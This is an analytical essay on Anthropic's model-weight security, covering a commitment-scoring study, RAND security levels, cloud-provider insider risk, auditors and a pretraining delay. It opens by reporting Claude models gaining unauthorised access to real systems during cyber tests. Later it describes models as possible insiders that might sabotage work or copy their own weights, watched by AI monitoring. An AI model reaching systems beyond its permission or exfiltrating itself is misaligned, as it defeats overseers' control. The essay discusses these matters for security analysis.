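In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a misconfiguration in another company's test environment let the models reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and another during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, to "a failure of operational security" as well as flaws in the models' behaviour.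 Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

These incidents are only indirect evidence about weight security, because they involved models reaching systems they shouldn't have rather than thieves copying weights. But a scorer could have read every policy Anthropic had published without learning that a contractor's test environment was misconfigured.

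### Would more disclosure help thieves?

Companies have a good reason to keep some security information private, because a thief who knows how fast data can leave a server or what sets off an alarm can plan around it. Wang and colleagues accept this, and add that a company may lack the authority to publish information it has shared with governments or other companies. But they argue that because at least one company met each weight-security indicator, others could probably make "Pareto improvements" by telling the public more without harming their own interests.

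The reply doesn't quite follow. OpenAI's description of its access system proves only that OpenAI was willing to publish it, and publishing it may still have been harmful. A company with a weak insider-threat programme also risks more by describing it than a company with a strong one does.

The reply is convincing for the points in this study, though, because the scorers asked for so little. Any competent attacker would already assume that a large AI company has some kind of insider-threat programme, and it's hard to see how a thief could use the one sentence about access that would probably have earned Anthropic its missing point.

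The reply is much less convincing for information that would show how good the safeguards are. To judge an insider programme, an outsider would want to know which actions it monitors, how quickly someone responds, and how often it misses a simulated theft, all of which a dishonest employee would also want to know. Even admitting that work is unfinished can help an attacker. When Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was still implementing two-party control, it also revealed that some systems probably didn't have it yet.

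Anthropic has chosen to publish only some information about its security. It told the UK government that it shared some of its security steps to advance public discussion of how AI companies can protect their models. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic publishes its security goals but redacts some details, partly to avoid informing attackers about its current protections. The unredacted version goes to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. Since so many people receive it, either the redacted details are only moderately sensitive, or Anthropic accepts some risk of a leak so that its staff can hold it to its goals.

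### How much does one point matter?

Each weight-security point is worth 33 percentage points, so Anthropic's score depends heavily on a few close decisions. If the scorers had granted the access point, Anthropic would have scored 100% for weight security and 25 of 30 points (83.3%) overall, level with OpenAI. If they had withheld the insider point, it would have scored 33% for weight security and 23 of 30 (76.7%), level with Google.

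Neither change would be unreasonable. Making both would bring the score back to 67%, but for the same two safeguards as OpenAI and Microsoft.

The scorers initially disagreed on 24.4% of all scores, which is another sign of uncertainty. If that rate applied independently to each of Anthropic's three weight-security scores, the chance of a disagreement on at least one would be about 57%. A one-point difference between two companies therefore shouldn't count for much, although an initial disagreement doesn't mean the final score was wrong.

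Wang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no indicators may leave out valuable information, and they published their evidence so that others could score it differently. More detailed scores would help, but adding them up would still be an odd way to measure security. In its roadmap, Anthropic describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". A company with excellent network defences but no checks on its staff may be easy to rob by bribing an engineer, even if its total score is high.

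### Which attackers could the safeguards stop?

Nevo and colleagues took a more useful approach in the RAND report on weight security that Wang and colleagues cite. They identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights, including exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords and bribing staff. They also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on the most capable attacker that a company at that level could probably stop. The resources in the table roughly illustrate the effort behind one attack.

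| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Approximate resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One skilled person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
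| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The study's indicators don't distinguish between these levels. A company at SL2 could earn all three points by describing its safeguards clearly, and so outscore a company at SL4 that published nothing and got zero.

In its roadmap, Anthropic describes its security partly by the attackers it hopes to stop, but it doesn't claim a RAND level. Its older standards allow a rough comparison. ASL-2 closely resembles SL2. ASL-3 covered criminal hackers, corporate spies and many insiders, which puts it near SL3, but RAND's SL3 covers insiders in general, while Anthropic has excluded sophisticated ones since May 2025. These standards are also targets Anthropic set for itself, so they don't show that its defences meet them.

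The roadmap's current aim is for weights to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. Anthropic candidly adds that it can't guarantee a specific level of protection against future attackers, who will adapt. "Most attackers" is a loose standard because most people who attack a company don't work for an intelligence service. Anthropic could meet this aim and still lose its weights to one of the few who do.

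Anthropic is also working on stronger protection. It wants to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, to harden its systems against attempts to compromise its weights and training. It has looked into isolated networks, which Nevo and colleagues recommended as a step towards SL5. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, though without equally strong physical security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

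Anthropic has also widened its idea of an insider to include its own models, which might try to sabotage its work or copy their own weights. By January 2027, it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI systems to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by models. The study's insider indicator doesn't test for threats from models.

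Two other well-known ratings of AI companies don't show how secure Anthropic's weights are either. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ in its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the highest grade in that edition. Its reviewers graded six broad areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, gave Anthropic 35% for risk management in July 2025, also the highest score among the companies it rated. Both organisations relied largely on what companies had written or told them, and neither tried to break into Anthropic's systems. Like the White House study, their ratings are better for comparing companies' stated practices than for estimating the chance of a theft.

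### Could Anthropic's cloud providers take the weights?

Anthropic runs much of its work on computers owned by other companies, including Amazon and Google, and Claude's weights have to be on those computers whenever it answers a question there. In late 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this probably put Anthropic in breach of its own ASL-3 standard.

Habryka's argument starts from Anthropic's promise to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams. The large cloud companies have many skilled engineers, own the buildings and machines, and control much of the software that Anthropic's runs on. Encryption protects stored weights, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Habryka concluded that a determined team inside a provider could probably take the weights whatever Anthropic did. If the promise covers such a team, Anthropic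 wasn't keeping it.

According to Habryka, Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied briefly that the May 2025 amendment on sophisticated insiders dealt with the problem. That is true only if people at the cloud companies count as insiders.

Habryka has the better argument on compliance, because the policy's wording suggests that its exception for insiders doesn't cover another company's executives. Anthropic can read the exception more broadly, but it should then say so in the policy, because few readers would expect that reading. Even on Anthropic's reading, the exception only excludes these executives from the threats the standard covers, and doesn't protect the weights from them.

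Amazon's and Google's managers seem unlikely to order the theft of Anthropic's weights, because both companies have invested heavily in Anthropic and a cloud provider caught stealing a customer's model could lose the trust of all its other customers. Theft by a rogue employee or a spy working at a provider is easier to imagine, since neither would care much about the company's reputation. Chips that keep data encrypted while using it can reduce this risk, though they may have flaws.

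Anthropic's dependence on these companies is changing. In October 2026 it added physical data-centre security and platform security to its roadmap, because it was building more of its own data centres and using more "bare-metal" machines. On a bare-metal machine, a customer runs its software directly on the hardware, without the provider's usual layer of software in between. This gives the provider's staff fewer ways to reach the weights, but makes Anthropic responsible for more of the defences.

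### Will outside auditors check?

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them. They suggest, for example, that each company publish a report on its actions six months after signing. Such a report would have made it much easier to settle whether Anthropic deserved the point it missed, but the public would still be relying on the company's word. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer in 2024 that the industry would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

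Outside auditors could also ease the conflict between openness and security. A company could privately show them its alarms, access records and test results, and they could publish a conclusion without details that would help a thief. The public would have to trust the auditors, but the auditors would have seen more than a policy document.

On 29 September 2026, the White House under President Trump secured a new set of voluntary promises from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to outside audits and to reviews by an independent board committee, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They also promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to prevent the models from hacking into computer systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to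 enforce it.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies later agreed that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The accord is mainly about what models do, and the commitments that Duball and Stan describe don't include protecting weights from theft, which was the subject of the 2023 commitment. Auditors may still examine parts of weight security, because restricted networks and close monitoring help control models as well as prevent theft. The standards due in January could explicitly include weight security. The accord provides the outside checks that the 2023 commitments lacked, but it doesn't yet clearly apply them to weights.

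In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws that would require testing, auditing and "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. If their work covers security as well as the models, they could learn far more about Anthropic's security than a scorer reading its website. They would also be insiders, so Anthropic would have to protect its weights against them too.

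In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

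The delay is stronger evidence of Anthropic's priorities than a policy document, because six weeks is a lot of time to lose when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also admitted that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Anthropic may still have been meeting its standard for existing models. But Amodei did not define the higher standard in that passage or name the attackers it should stop, so outsiders have little to check when training begins.
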